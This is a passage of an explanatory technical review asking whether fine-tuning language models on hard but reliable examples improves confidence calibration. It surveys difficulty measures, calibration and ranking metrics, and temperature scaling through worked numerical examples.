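# Does fine-tuning on hard but reliable examples improve the calibration of language model confidence?

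## What the claim says and what counts as a hard but reliable example

A language model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. After a model's initial training on large amounts of text, developers usually fine-tune it before release, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. This can change the model's confidence as well as its answers, so the choice of examples might affect calibration. The claim is that fine-tuning on hard but reliable examples, meaning questions the model finds difficult but still answers correctly, improves the model's calibration.

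Fine-tuning on hard but reliable examples might improve calibration by correcting underconfidence. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on answers it gives with 40% confidence. Training it on its own correct answers should raise its confidence, bringing it closer to its accuracy. But its confidence may also rise on wrong answers. No published experiment seems to vary difficulty and reliability separately and then measure calibration, so most of the evidence bears on only one half of the claim at a time.

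Accuracy alone does not tell a user which answers to trust. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) compare a model that has lower confidence in its wrong answers with one that has equal confidence in all its answers. Both are right 90% of the time, but only the first model's confidence helps a user decide which answers to check. The problem is worse when no person reads the output, because an automated system may use confidence to decide whether to act, ask or stop. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues make a similar point about passing doubtful cases to a fallback. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also reviewed the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures.

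### Fine-tuning, and what it acts on

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce chosen answers to chosen prompts. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. SFT adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside it that determine those probabilities) so that the tokens of the chosen answer become more probable. For a prompt x and an answer y of T tokens, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, write the quantity to minimise as

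loss = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The loss is zero if the model gives every token of the answer a probability of 1, and it grows as those probabilities shrink. The formula has no term for whether the answer is true or how confident the model should be.

The pseudocode in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) outlines a fine-tuning run. The program joins prompt and answer, masks the prompt so that only the answer's tokens count toward the loss, computes the loss on a small batch, and updates only the LoRA weights. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, freezes the original model and trains a small set of added weights, which takes far fewer computing resources than updating the whole model. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) updated the whole model. They cite earlier work in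 which LoRA preserved more of a model's ability outside the training subject but improved it less within that subject, so a result from one method may not carry over to the other.

### Which confidence?

Calibration is different from discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. A model that is right on 70% of questions and reports 70% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated on that set, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, use this kind of constant predictor to argue that calibration is not enough. They also point out that calibration depends on the set of questions as well as the model, since the same model is badly overconfident on just the questions it got wrong. A general rise in confidence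 after fine-tuning could therefore close an underconfident model's average gap between confidence and accuracy without improving how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

A model's confidence can be measured in several ways. Token-probability confidence uses the probabilities the model assigns to the words of its answer, usually adjusted for length. Stated confidence is what the model writes when asked how sure it is, such as "80%". A third method is to ask the model the same question repeatedly and count how many of the answers agree.

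These can give very different results for the same model. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) compared ChatGPT's stated confidence with answer probabilities estimated from ten samples per question. On trivia questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.068 for stated confidence and 0.140 for the sampled estimate. Matta and colleagues found the opposite ranking when they tested a Qwen reasoning model on 1,500 factual questions. Agreement among 16 samples had a calibration error of 0.251, while stated confidence and a true-or-false self-check both had errors of 0.70 or more. The two studies used different models, questions and error formulas, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that which signal looks better can depend on the method of comparison, even when the answers are the same. Stated confidence is a particular problem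 in small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that, under simple prompting, instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

A claim that a model is "better calibrated" needs to specify whether it means the model's token probabilities or its stated confidence. SFT on plain answers directly changes token probabilities, but it takes an experiment to find out whether stated confidence changes with them.

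### Measuring "hard" and measuring "reliable"

Researchers have no agreed measure of difficulty, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They use three measures: the length of the worked solution, the model's loss on that solution, and the pass rate, which is the share of repeated attempts at a question that a model gets right. They compute the loss with the formula above, before any fine-tuning. Losses on their examples ranged from 0.4 to 2.2, which correspond to typical token probabilities of about 67% for the easiest and 11% for the hardest. *Rethinking Data Selection* (Pandia, Misra and Ettinger, 2026) uses measures closely related to the loss, including perplexity, which is 1 divided by the typical token probability, and the typical probability itself, averaged over the passes of a training run. This average can be computed only after a complete run, so it partly reflects how quickly the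 model learns an answer, not just how hard the question was beforehand.

For multiple-choice questions, difficulty can be measured more directly from the probabilities the model gives to the option letters. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) records the probability of the correct option, the entropy (how widely the model spreads its probability over the options) and the margin between the top two options. These measures can conflict. If a model puts 95% on a wrong option, at most 5% is left for the correct one, so the question counts as very hard by the first measure but easy by entropy and margin. Selecting questions by the correct option's probability therefore finds those where the model is confident and wrong, as well as those where it is unsure, while selecting by entropy finds only the unsure ones.

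How hard a question is also depends on the model answering it. The pass rates in Liu and colleagues' data came from 32 attempts per question by a 72-billion-parameter model, but the models they fine-tuned were far smaller. A question that the large model gets right half the time may be too hard for a small one. In their results, the useful range of difficulty shifted with the strength of the model being trained. Testing the claim about hard but reliable examples therefore requires pass rates from the model being fine-tuned.

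The simplest test of reliability compares one answer with an answer key. A stricter test samples several answers and keeps the question only if the most common one is correct. Neither test checks the reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts the correct answers that one small model gave with faulty reasoning into six types, including "Miracle Steps", where the model reaches the right result with no intelligible derivation. *Gazal-R1* (2025) describes the same weakness in medical multiple-choice training, where a correct letter can follow a false or illogical argument.

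Difficulty and reliability are also less independent than the phrase "hard but reliable" suggests. If we sample from the model's unaltered probabilities, an answer with a probability of 30% will appear in about 30% of the samples. So if low probability makes an example hard and frequent success makes it reliable, hardly any example can be both. An example can still count as both in a few ways. The right answer may be the most likely one without being probable, at 40%, say, when each wrong answer is at 10% or less, in which case it will usually win a vote among the samples. The pass rate may be intermediate, such as six out of eight. Or difficulty and reliability may be based on different kinds of confidence, as when a model's stated confidence is 50% on questions that it nearly always gets right. These are different sets of examples, so an experiment on one does not test the others.

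### The four SliCK categories

Gekhman and colleagues introduced SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), the best-known method for grading what a model can already answer. For each question, they built ten prompts, each starting with four solved questions of the same kind. They ran the model on every prompt once with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, and sixteen times with random sampling at a temperature of 0.5. A temperature below 1 makes the most probable tokens even more likely to be chosen, so at 0.5 a 60–40 choice between two tokens becomes roughly 69–31. This gives 10 greedy and 160 sampled answers per question, and the question's category depends on which of them are right.

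| Category | Rule | Example question and answer | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All ten greedy answers are right | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers are right, but not all | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | No greedy answer is right, but at least one sampled answer is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
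| Unknown | No answer is right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

The shares are for PaLM 2-S, a Google model, on a set of short factual questions. The threshold for "known" is low, since one right answer in 160 is enough for WeaklyKnown. However, an answer counts as right only if it exactly matches the reference answer. Of 100 mismatches the team inspected, 10 were paraphrases or answers at a different level of detail, so a few Unknown questions probably belong in a higher category. The categories also vary with subject matter. More than half of the questions asking which country something is in were HighlyKnown, against about 3% of those asking where a person was educated. A researcher who selects by category without balancing the question types will therefore change the topic as well as the difficulty.

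MaybeKnown comes closest to "hard but reliable". The fit is loose, though, because the category stretches from one right greedy answer in ten to nine in ten, and only the upper part of that range is reliable in any ordinary sense. Some HighlyKnown questions may qualify too. Greedy decoding returns the favourite however weak it is, so an answer with a probability of 40% can come out right on all ten prompts. WeaklyKnown questions are hard, and the model can reach the right answer, but it does not do so dependably. (Matta and colleagues use the name SliCK for plain agreement among samples, which involves neither an answer key nor these four categories.)

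### Three readings of the claim

With these distinctions in hand, the claim splits into versions that predict different things.

The most natural reading of "hard but reliable" is that the model is unsure but usually right. These examples are the upper part of MaybeKnown, plus any HighlyKnown questions the model gets right without much confidence. The model may well be underconfident on them, in which case raising its confidence would improve its calibration.

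A looser reading includes questions that the model usually gets wrong, but for which someone has sampled many attempts and kept a correct one. WeaklyKnown and the bottom of MaybeKnown fall under this reading. The model did produce the correct example, but only the check used to select it is reliable. If a model succeeds once in twenty tries, its calibrated confidence is 5%. Training that raises this confidence improves calibration only if the success rate on such questions rises with it.

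The word "hard" sometimes also includes facts that are new to the model but come with a trustworthy label, which is SliCK's Unknown category with a good answer key. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, by Wang, Shi and colleagues, reports that data in line with a model's prior knowledge induces overconfidence, while new knowledge improves calibration. This result bears on the difficulty half of the claim, but it cannot show what happens when a model trains on difficult questions that it gets right, because the model could not have answered questions about the new facts itself. The claim covers only cases where the model is unsure but usually right, or where it is usually wrong and someone found a correct attempt.

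### How luck gets in

Correct answers to hard multiple-choice questions are often lucky guesses. If a model knows the answers to 20 of 100 hard questions with four options each and guesses on the other 80, a quarter of its guesses, or 20, are right. A filter that keeps every correct answer then keeps 40 examples, half of which are lucky guesses. This proportion depends heavily on how hard the questions are. Guesses make up one in seven correct answers if the model knows 60 of the 100, and more than four in five if it knows only 5.

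Requiring correct answers to have low confidence can make this worse, because lucky guesses are likely to meet that requirement. The 25% guessing rate may also be too low. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) cites evidence that models generally beat chance when given only the options, without the question. At a guessing rate of 35%, the 80 unknown questions would yield 28 lucky answers, which would outnumber the correct answers based on knowledge.

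The obvious remedy is to ask each question several times. If the guesses were independent, asking five times and requiring at least three right answers would let through about 8 of the 80 guessed questions, and the share of kept examples that were lucky guesses would fall from half to under a third. Requiring five right answers would remove nearly all the lucky guesses. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) puts the chance of guessing correctly ten times out of ten at 0.0000001, which is the figure for questions with five options.

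But models do not guess purely at random. In *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fitted a statistical model to the answers of 189 language models on 31,554 multiple-choice questions. It allowed each language model to drift towards particular option positions as the questions became too hard for it. Including this drift improved the accuracy of predictions on unseen results only slightly, from 0.8380 to 0.8395. The design of *SCOPE* (2025) rests on the stronger assumption that a model will keep choosing the same wrong option on a question it does not know. In the extreme case, a model that answers C whenever it is stuck gets the same 20 or so of the 80 unknown questions right every time. Half of the kept examples are then still correct by luck, however many times each question is asked.

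Shuffling the options breaks that pattern, but we must then decide how much consistency to require. Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks*, gave models 26 versions of each question from a medical exam, with options reordered, removed or replaced by "none of the above". MedLlama3, a small medical model, got 74% of the original questions right. The share that would count as reliable was 73% if most versions had to be right and 18% if all of them did. For GPT-4o, the three figures were 85%, 91% and 73%. Requiring every version to be right probably excludes many questions the model can answer, since a model with an independent 95% chance on each version would get all 26 right only about a quarter of the time. Requiring only a majority is lenient, because 16 of the 26 versions have just two or three options.

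Open-ended questions are harder to answer correctly by guessing, but a model can still do it. In Gekhman and colleagues' WeaklyKnown example, the model's answers for Scott McGrew's occupation included film director, actor and musician as well as journalist. Since there are relatively few common occupations, one correct answer in 160 samples is weak evidence that the model knew the fact at all.

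## How calibration and its changes are measured

To find out whether fine-tuning improved a model's calibration, a researcher can give the model the same test questions before and after training. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that each answer needs only two numbers: a confidence p between 0 and 1, and an outcome y, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Some measures assess calibration, others assess discrimination, and a few mix the two.

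Suppose a model answers ten questions. It has 70% confidence in five of its answers, and four of those are right. It has 20% confidence in the other five, and two of those are right. The model is right 60% of the time, but its average confidence is 45%, so it is underconfident.

### Expected calibration error and its direction

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the most common measure of calibration. To compute it, we sort the answers into bins by confidence, such as 0–10%, 10–20% and so on, and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right:

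ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) · |accₖ − confₖ|

N is the number of answers, nₖ is the number in bin k, and accₖ and confₖ are that bin's accuracy and average confidence. In the example, the 70% answers are right 80% of the time, a gap of 0.10, and the 20% answers are right 40% of the time, a gap of 0.20. Each bin holds half the answers, so ECE is 0.15. Some researchers square the gaps, average the squares and take the square root, which gives large gaps more weight. This root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error is 0.158 for the same ten answers.

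A reliability diagram plots the same bins, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The model is underconfident in bins whose points lie above the diagonal and overconfident in bins whose points lie below it. Both points in the example, at (0.2, 0.4) and (0.7, 0.8), lie above the diagonal.

*Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) notes that ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so it doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Suppose fine-tuning raised the model's confidence from 70% to 90% on some questions and from 20% to 60% on others, without changing its answers. The model would become as overconfident as it was underconfident before. ECE would be 0.15 both times, and a researcher who looked only at ECE would conclude that training had no effect.

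The simplest remedy is to report average confidence minus accuracy as well:

signed gap = (1/N) Σᵢ pᵢ − (1/N) Σᵢ yᵢ

In the example, the signed gap goes from −0.15 before training to +0.15 afterwards. Its absolute value never exceeds the ECE computed on the same answers, and the two are equal when every bin errs in the same direction. *Chinese Decision* (2026), which describes a family of models that output probabilities for decisions, uses this fact to conclude that nearly all of one model's calibration error on general questions was overconfidence, because its ECE was 2.89% and its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 2.89 points. The signed gap is a poor measure by itself, though, because overconfidence on some answers can cancel underconfidence on others.

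### The Brier score and log loss

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and needs no bins:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

In the example, the squared error is 0.09 for each right answer at 70% and 0.49 for the wrong one. At 20%, it is 0.64 for each right answer and 0.04 for each wrong one. The errors add up to 2.25, and dividing by the ten answers gives a Brier score of 0.225, where lower is better.

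The Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probability. Lower scores are better. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while reporting 100% gives 0.30.

We can split the score into three parts, using the same bins as before. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, gives the standard version, which the meteorologist Allan Murphy introduced in 1973:

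Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σₖ (nₖ / N) · (confₖ − accₖ)²

resolution = Σₖ (nₖ / N) · (accₖ − acc)²

uncertainty = acc · (1 − acc)

Here acc is the accuracy over all answers. Reliability measures miscalibration, so lower values are better, and it is unrelated to whether a training example is reliable. Resolution measures how much accuracy varies between bins. Higher values are better and mean that the model's confidence does more to separate right answers from wrong ones. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy and is greatest when the model is right half the time. For the ten answers, reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty is 0.025 − 0.040 + 0.240 = 0.225.

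The split matters because fine-tuning usually changes accuracy too. If accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, the uncertainty term falls from 0.24 to 0.16, so the Brier score can improve by 0.08 even if the model's confidence is no better calibrated and no more informative.

Severe overconfidence in one group of answers can outweigh good calibration everywhere else. Siegert illustrates this with an event whose true chance is equally likely to be 5%, 15%, 25%, 35%, 45% or 55%. A forecaster reports the true chance except in the 55% cases, where it reports 100%. This error adds 0.034 to the Brier score through the reliability term, while the forecaster's resolution subtracts only 0.029. Always reporting the average, 30%, would give a better score.

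Log loss is another strictly proper score:

log loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ [yᵢ · ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) · ln(1 − pᵢ)]

Log loss penalizes confident errors far more heavily than the Brier score does. The log loss for a wrong answer is 4.6 at 99% confidence and 9.2 at 99.99%, while the Brier penalty barely changes and cannot exceed 1. A few extreme errors can therefore dominate a model's log loss. For multiple-choice questions, researchers often use a version based only on the probability the model gave the correct option, whichever option it chose.

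*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that every strictly proper score splits into the same three parts, so log loss does too. The binned formulas are exact only if confidence takes a few distinct values. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan remove that limit in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020). They first recalibrate the confidences by replacing them with the best-fitting accuracies that never fall as confidence rises. Miscalibration is how much recalibration improves the score. Discrimination is how much better the recalibrated score is than the score for reporting the average accuracy every time. In the example, log loss is 0.652. It falls to 0.587 after recalibration, and reporting 60% every time gives 0.673, so miscalibration is 0.065 and discrimination is 0.086.

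### Measures of ranking

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counted as half:

AUROC = P(p⁺ > p⁻) + ½ · P(p⁺ = p⁻)

where p⁺ is the confidence of a right answer and p⁻ that of a wrong one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance. The example has six right answers and four wrong ones, which make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, ties in 10 and has lower confidence in 2. AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24, or 0.71.

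The risk–coverage curve describes what happens when a system answers only the questions on which it is most confident. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is its error rate on them. In the example, answering only the five questions with 70% confidence gives a risk of 20%, and answering all ten gives 40%. The area under the curve (AURC) averages the risk over every level of coverage:

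AURC = (1/N) Σₘ errₘ, for m = 1 to N

where errₘ is the error rate among the m most confident answers. Lower is better. If tied answers share their group's average error rate, AURC is 0.27 for the ten answers.

A more accurate model tends to have a lower AURC even if its confidence is uninformative. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports excess AURC, which is the model's AURC minus that of a perfect ranking with the same number of errors. A perfect ranking of the ten answers would put all six right answers first, giving an AURC of 0.11, so the excess is 0.16.

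The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) rests on a similar idea but also works when quality is a matter of degree, as in translation. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) defines it as

PRR = (A − A_random) / (A_perfect − A_random)

where A is the area under a curve of the average quality of the remaining outputs as the system rejects the least confident ones. A PRR of 1 matches a perfect ranking, 0 matches random rejection, and a negative value is worse than random. The ten answers have a PRR of about 0.45. The paper calls this calibration, but PRR depends only on the order of the outputs, so it measures discrimination. A fall in PRR after fine-tuning does not show that the model has become over- or underconfident.

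In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) argue that AUROC may rise with accuracy because a model that understands a task better has more information for judging its answers, even if it uses that information no better. They recommend meta-d′, a measure from psychology for tasks with two possible answers. The ordinary d′ measures how well the model distinguishes the two kinds of case, in standard deviations. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal judge would need to produce the model's confidence ratings. Meta-d′ divided by d′ is 1 if the model's confidence uses all the available information and lower if it uses only some of it. All three models they tested, including GPT-5, scored below 1 on all three tasks. The method assumes a particular statistical model of how judgments arise, and researchers have recently questioned whether the ratio is fully independent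 of task skill.

Fine-tuning can also raise AUROC by removing errors. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) compared successive versions of several models on multiple-choice questions that the older version had got wrong with at least 70% confidence. From Google's Gemma 3 27B to Gemma 4 31B, AUROC rose from 0.565 to 0.771. The newer model got 83% of those questions right, but its confidence on the ones it still got wrong fell by less than three points. From Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.5, AUROC rose from 0.708 to 0.798, but the newer model corrected only 35% of the confident errors, and its confidence on the rest fell by eight points. Only the Claude result shows a model becoming better at assigning low confidence to its wrong answers. The same breakdown would be useful for any fine-tuning experiment that reports a higher AUROC.

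Errors in collecting the confidences can matter more than the choice of measure. The first version of Cacioli's paper reported a near-chance AUROC of 0.530 for GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. The program that read the model's replies had recorded a confidence of 50 whenever it could not find one, which happened on 980 of 1,500 questions. Without those entries, AUROC was 0.800. A fine-tuned model may be especially prone to this problem if training on plain answers makes it less likely to follow the requested format.

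AUROC also becomes imprecise when a model makes few mistakes. Cacioli's paper divides the questions into six subject areas, and the typical model made 20 errors in each. The 95% intervals for the AUROC in each area were typically about 0.20 wide, enough to hide most plausible effects of fine-tuning.

### How the measures can disagree

Suppose fine-tuning changes only the example model's confidence and none of its ten answers. The table compares the starting point with three possible results, using ten equal-width bins for ECE.

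| Confidence | Signed gap | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: 70% on five answers, 20% on five | −0.15 | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.652 | 0.71 |
| Raised to match accuracy: 80% and 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.587 | 0.71 |
| 60% on every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.673 | 0.50 |
| 95% on right answers, 85% on wrong ones | +0.31 | 0.37 | 0.291 | 0.790 | 1.00 |

Raising the confidences to 80% and 40% removes the calibration error completely. AUROC stays the same because the order of the answers has not changed, so a user who wants to check the four least trustworthy answers will still pick from the same five. One would hope for this result if fine-tuning only corrected underconfidence.

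If the model gives every answer 60% confidence, ECE is also zero, as it would be for the constant predictor that Matta and colleagues describe. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, warn against relying on ECE alone for this reason, and *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs ECE with AUROC to detect such cases. The Brier score and log loss also reveal the problem here, since both are worse than at the start.

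The last row shows the reverse pattern. AUROC is perfect because every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, but ECE has more than doubled. A system that checked every answer below 90% would find all the errors, but a person who believed the stated 85% would trust four wrong answers. Servajean and Servajean give a more extreme case, with 100% confidence on every right answer and 99% on every wrong one. The Brier score and log loss are worst in this row despite its perfect ranking, so neither can replace a separate measure of ranking.

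### Why a lower ECE can mislead

The choice of bins affects ECE. With ten equal bins, the last row of the table has an ECE of 0.37. With five, confidences of 85% and 95% fall into the same bin, so the slight underconfidence on right answers cancels part of the overconfidence on wrong ones, and ECE drops to 0.31. Reliability diagrams also depend on the choice of bins. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted one set of rain forecasts for Niamey, in Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins and got drastically different pictures. Their recalibration method avoids this by choosing the bins from the data.

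A small test set tends to make ECE too high. If a bin holds 20 answers, each with a 70% chance of being right, its accuracy will miss 70% by about 8 points on average by chance, and ECE counts a miss in either direction as error. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times, with 200 answers and 15 bins each time. The measured error was consistently well above its true value of zero.

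They found that this bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models. A real improvement can therefore look smaller than it is, because the better model's score contains more of the bias. The bias can also lead to a poor choice of correction method. For each of ten image classifiers, the team used the usual binned error to choose among three correction methods, then compared that choice with the one based on a more careful estimate of the true error. The choices matched for only three classifiers. They matched for seven when the team used its own measure, which puts equal numbers of answers in each bin and uses as many bins as it can while accuracy still rises from bin to bin. Bins with equal numbers of answers generally gave less biased estimates than bins of equal width.

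Pooling subjects can also hide errors. *Chinese Decision* reports a pooled ECE of 0.28%, but errors of 1.1% to 4.0% in each subject area. The pooled figure was lower because overconfidence in one area cancelled underconfidence in another within the same bins. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of questions could produce the same effect if it raised confidence in only some subjects.

In April 2025, Scale AI, a company that evaluates models and supplies training data, published a clear example of misleading improvement. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked four OpenAI reasoning models to state their confidence in their answers on Humanity's Last Exam, a test on which all four were usually wrong. They measured calibration using RMS calibration error. As a baseline, they kept each model's answers and replaced its confidences with random numbers from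 0 to 100.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error | Error with random confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57% | 39% |
| o3-mini | 13.4% | 96% | 80% | 42% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83% | 45% |

The calibration error for o3 was less than half that of o1, mostly because o3 reported lower confidence on a test where nearly any reduction would help. Each model's error is close to its average confidence minus its accuracy, which is about 35 points for o3 and 85 for o1. If o3 had reported 20% confidence for every answer, its error would have been close to zero. Its actual confidence scores did not do significantly better than random numbers, and a plot of its accuracy at each confidence level showed no strong relation between the two.

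The same tendency hurt o3's calibration on GSM8K, a set of simple mathematics problems. It got 96.7% of them right but had an average confidence of 84% and a calibration error of 24%. The other three models were at or near 100% confidence and had errors of 3% or 4%. Asking o3 to explain its confidence score cut its error to 9% with almost no change in accuracy, even though it still gave no explanation. Its confidence carried some information, since it was much lower on the hard test than on the easy one, but that doesn't show it could separate right answers from wrong ones within a test.

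Conversely, an easy test would make fine-tuning that raises confidence look better than it is. A fair comparison needs AUROC or excess AURC alongside ECE, and a test on which the model's accuracy is not close to 0% or 100%.

### Temperature scaling as a diagnostic

Temperature scaling offers a way to separate a change in the level of confidence from a change in what the model can tell apart. A model computes a raw score, z, for each option and converts the scores to probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number T before the conversion:

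pⱼ = exp(zⱼ / T) / Σₖ exp(zₖ / T)

As in sampling, a T below 1 makes the probabilities more extreme, while a T above 1 makes them more even. The most probable option stays the same, so accuracy does not change when the model always picks it. After training, researchers choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on questions set aside for this purpose. *Lev-3B* (2026), for example, tries 121 values between 0.25 and 4.

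Suppose we fine-tune one copy of a model on hard but reliable examples and another on easy ones, and the hard-example copy has a lower ECE. We then rescale each copy with its own temperature, fitted on the same held-out questions, and compare the two on new questions. If the difference disappears, the training data changed the overall level of confidence but not how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Developers could have got the same benefit by fitting a temperature, without collecting hard examples. If one copy still has a better AUROC or excess AURC, its training data had an effect that temperature scaling cannot reproduce.

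With two options, a temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds. Confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or 75%. Confidence of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, which become 2 to 1, or 67%. If one copy has confidences of 90% and 80% in two answers, and the other has 75% and 67% in the same answers, a single temperature accounts for the whole difference.

*Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) argues that researchers should compare models' log loss only after rescaling each model's confidence with its best temperature. It also cautions that log loss still depends heavily on accuracy. Two copies with different accuracy may therefore differ in log loss after this rescaling even if their confidence is equally informative.

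In a recent experiment by Gao and colleagues, the difference remained after temperature scaling. They trained four small models on multiple-choice questions using two methods. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, rewards correct answers. The other method uses the Brier score to train the probabilities the model gives to the options after it has reasoned about the question. The team fitted a temperature to every trained model before comparing them, and the models trained with the Brier score still had lower excess AURC in all four cases, by 0.080 to 0.132. Before scaling, the GRPO models had put at least 99% confidence on 61% to 69% of their wrong answers, compared with about 1% or less for the Brier-trained models. Scaling made those confidences less extreme but left their order largely unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning on the answers alone fell between the two methods on both Brier score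 and AURC. The experiment varied the training method, not the difficulty or correctness of the examples, so it shows that the diagnostic works but does not test whether hard or reliable examples improve calibration.

Rescaling is guaranteed to preserve the ranking of answers by confidence across questions only when each question has two options. Suppose a model gives three options 60%, 20% and 20% on one question, and 55%, 44% and 1% on another. It starts out more confident in its answer to the first question, but at a temperature of 2 its top probabilities become 46% and 49%, so the order reverses. The higher temperature moves probability from the top answer to the others, and the first question has two plausible alternatives while the second has only one. The ranking of open-ended answers can also change, because the model chooses each token from a vocabulary of many thousands.

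These changes are usually small. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, tested temperature scaling on three image classifiers with 100 categories. It consistently lowered ECE but left excess AURC largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks, which can reorder the answers much more, reduced excess AURC the most. With more than two options, scaling may change AUROC, so a researcher should compute it before and after.

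Stated confidence has no raw scores to divide, but we can treat "right" and "wrong" as two options and rescale their log-odds. This preserves the ranking of the answers, but it cannot move a confidence across 50%, so it cannot correct a model that reports 85% on answers that are usually wrong. It also cannot change 70% and 20% to 80% and 40%, as in the table, because the first number becomes more extreme and the second less so. An older method called Platt scaling can make both corrections because it fits a constant shift as well as a scale. It also preserves the ranking as long as the fitted scale is positive. Platt scaling is therefore the better version of the diagnostic for stated confidence, since a failure of temperature scaling alone might mean only that the model needed a shift.

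The held-out questions used to fit a temperature must resemble the test questions. In *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), a fitted temperature cut ECE from 0.188 to 0.033 on one type of question, mainly by lowering average confidence from 87% to 70% when accuracy was 68%. But a temperature fitted on the paper's synthetic questions raised log loss on public datasets, in one case from 0.123 to 0.232. If a fitted temperature doesn't remove the difference in calibration between two models, one possible reason is a poor match between the held-out and test questions.

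The diagnostic is also of little use when a model is almost certain of every answer. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found that the models it tested on scientific questions put nearly all their probability on a single answer token. The paper argues that the remaining differences in the scores are mostly noise, which no temperature can turn into useful confidence. Even a successful fit can leave confidence uninformative. When *Re-Examining Calibration* (2022) applied temperature scaling to a question-answering model, ECE fell, but every confidence ended up between 10% and 50%, with most of them close together, so users still had little basis for deciding which answers to reject.

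## What the training objective predicts

Supervised fine-tuning minimises a loss with no term for confidence, yet under the right conditions that loss favours honest probabilities. The loss is called cross-entropy, and for each training answer it is the negative log of the probability the model gives to that answer. Suppose a model cannot tell a group of questions apart, and answer A is right for 70% of them while B is right for the other 30%. If the model gives A a probability of p every time, its average loss is

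−0.7 · ln p − 0.3 · ln(1 − p)

When the true frequency is 0.7, the expected log loss is 0.69 at p = 0.5, 0.61 at p = 0.7 and 0.76 at p = 0.9. The loss is lowest at exactly p = 0.7, so the model does best when its probability matches the true frequency. But the loss depends on the frequency in the training data, and selecting hard but reliable examples deliberately changes that frequency.

### When a low loss means good calibration

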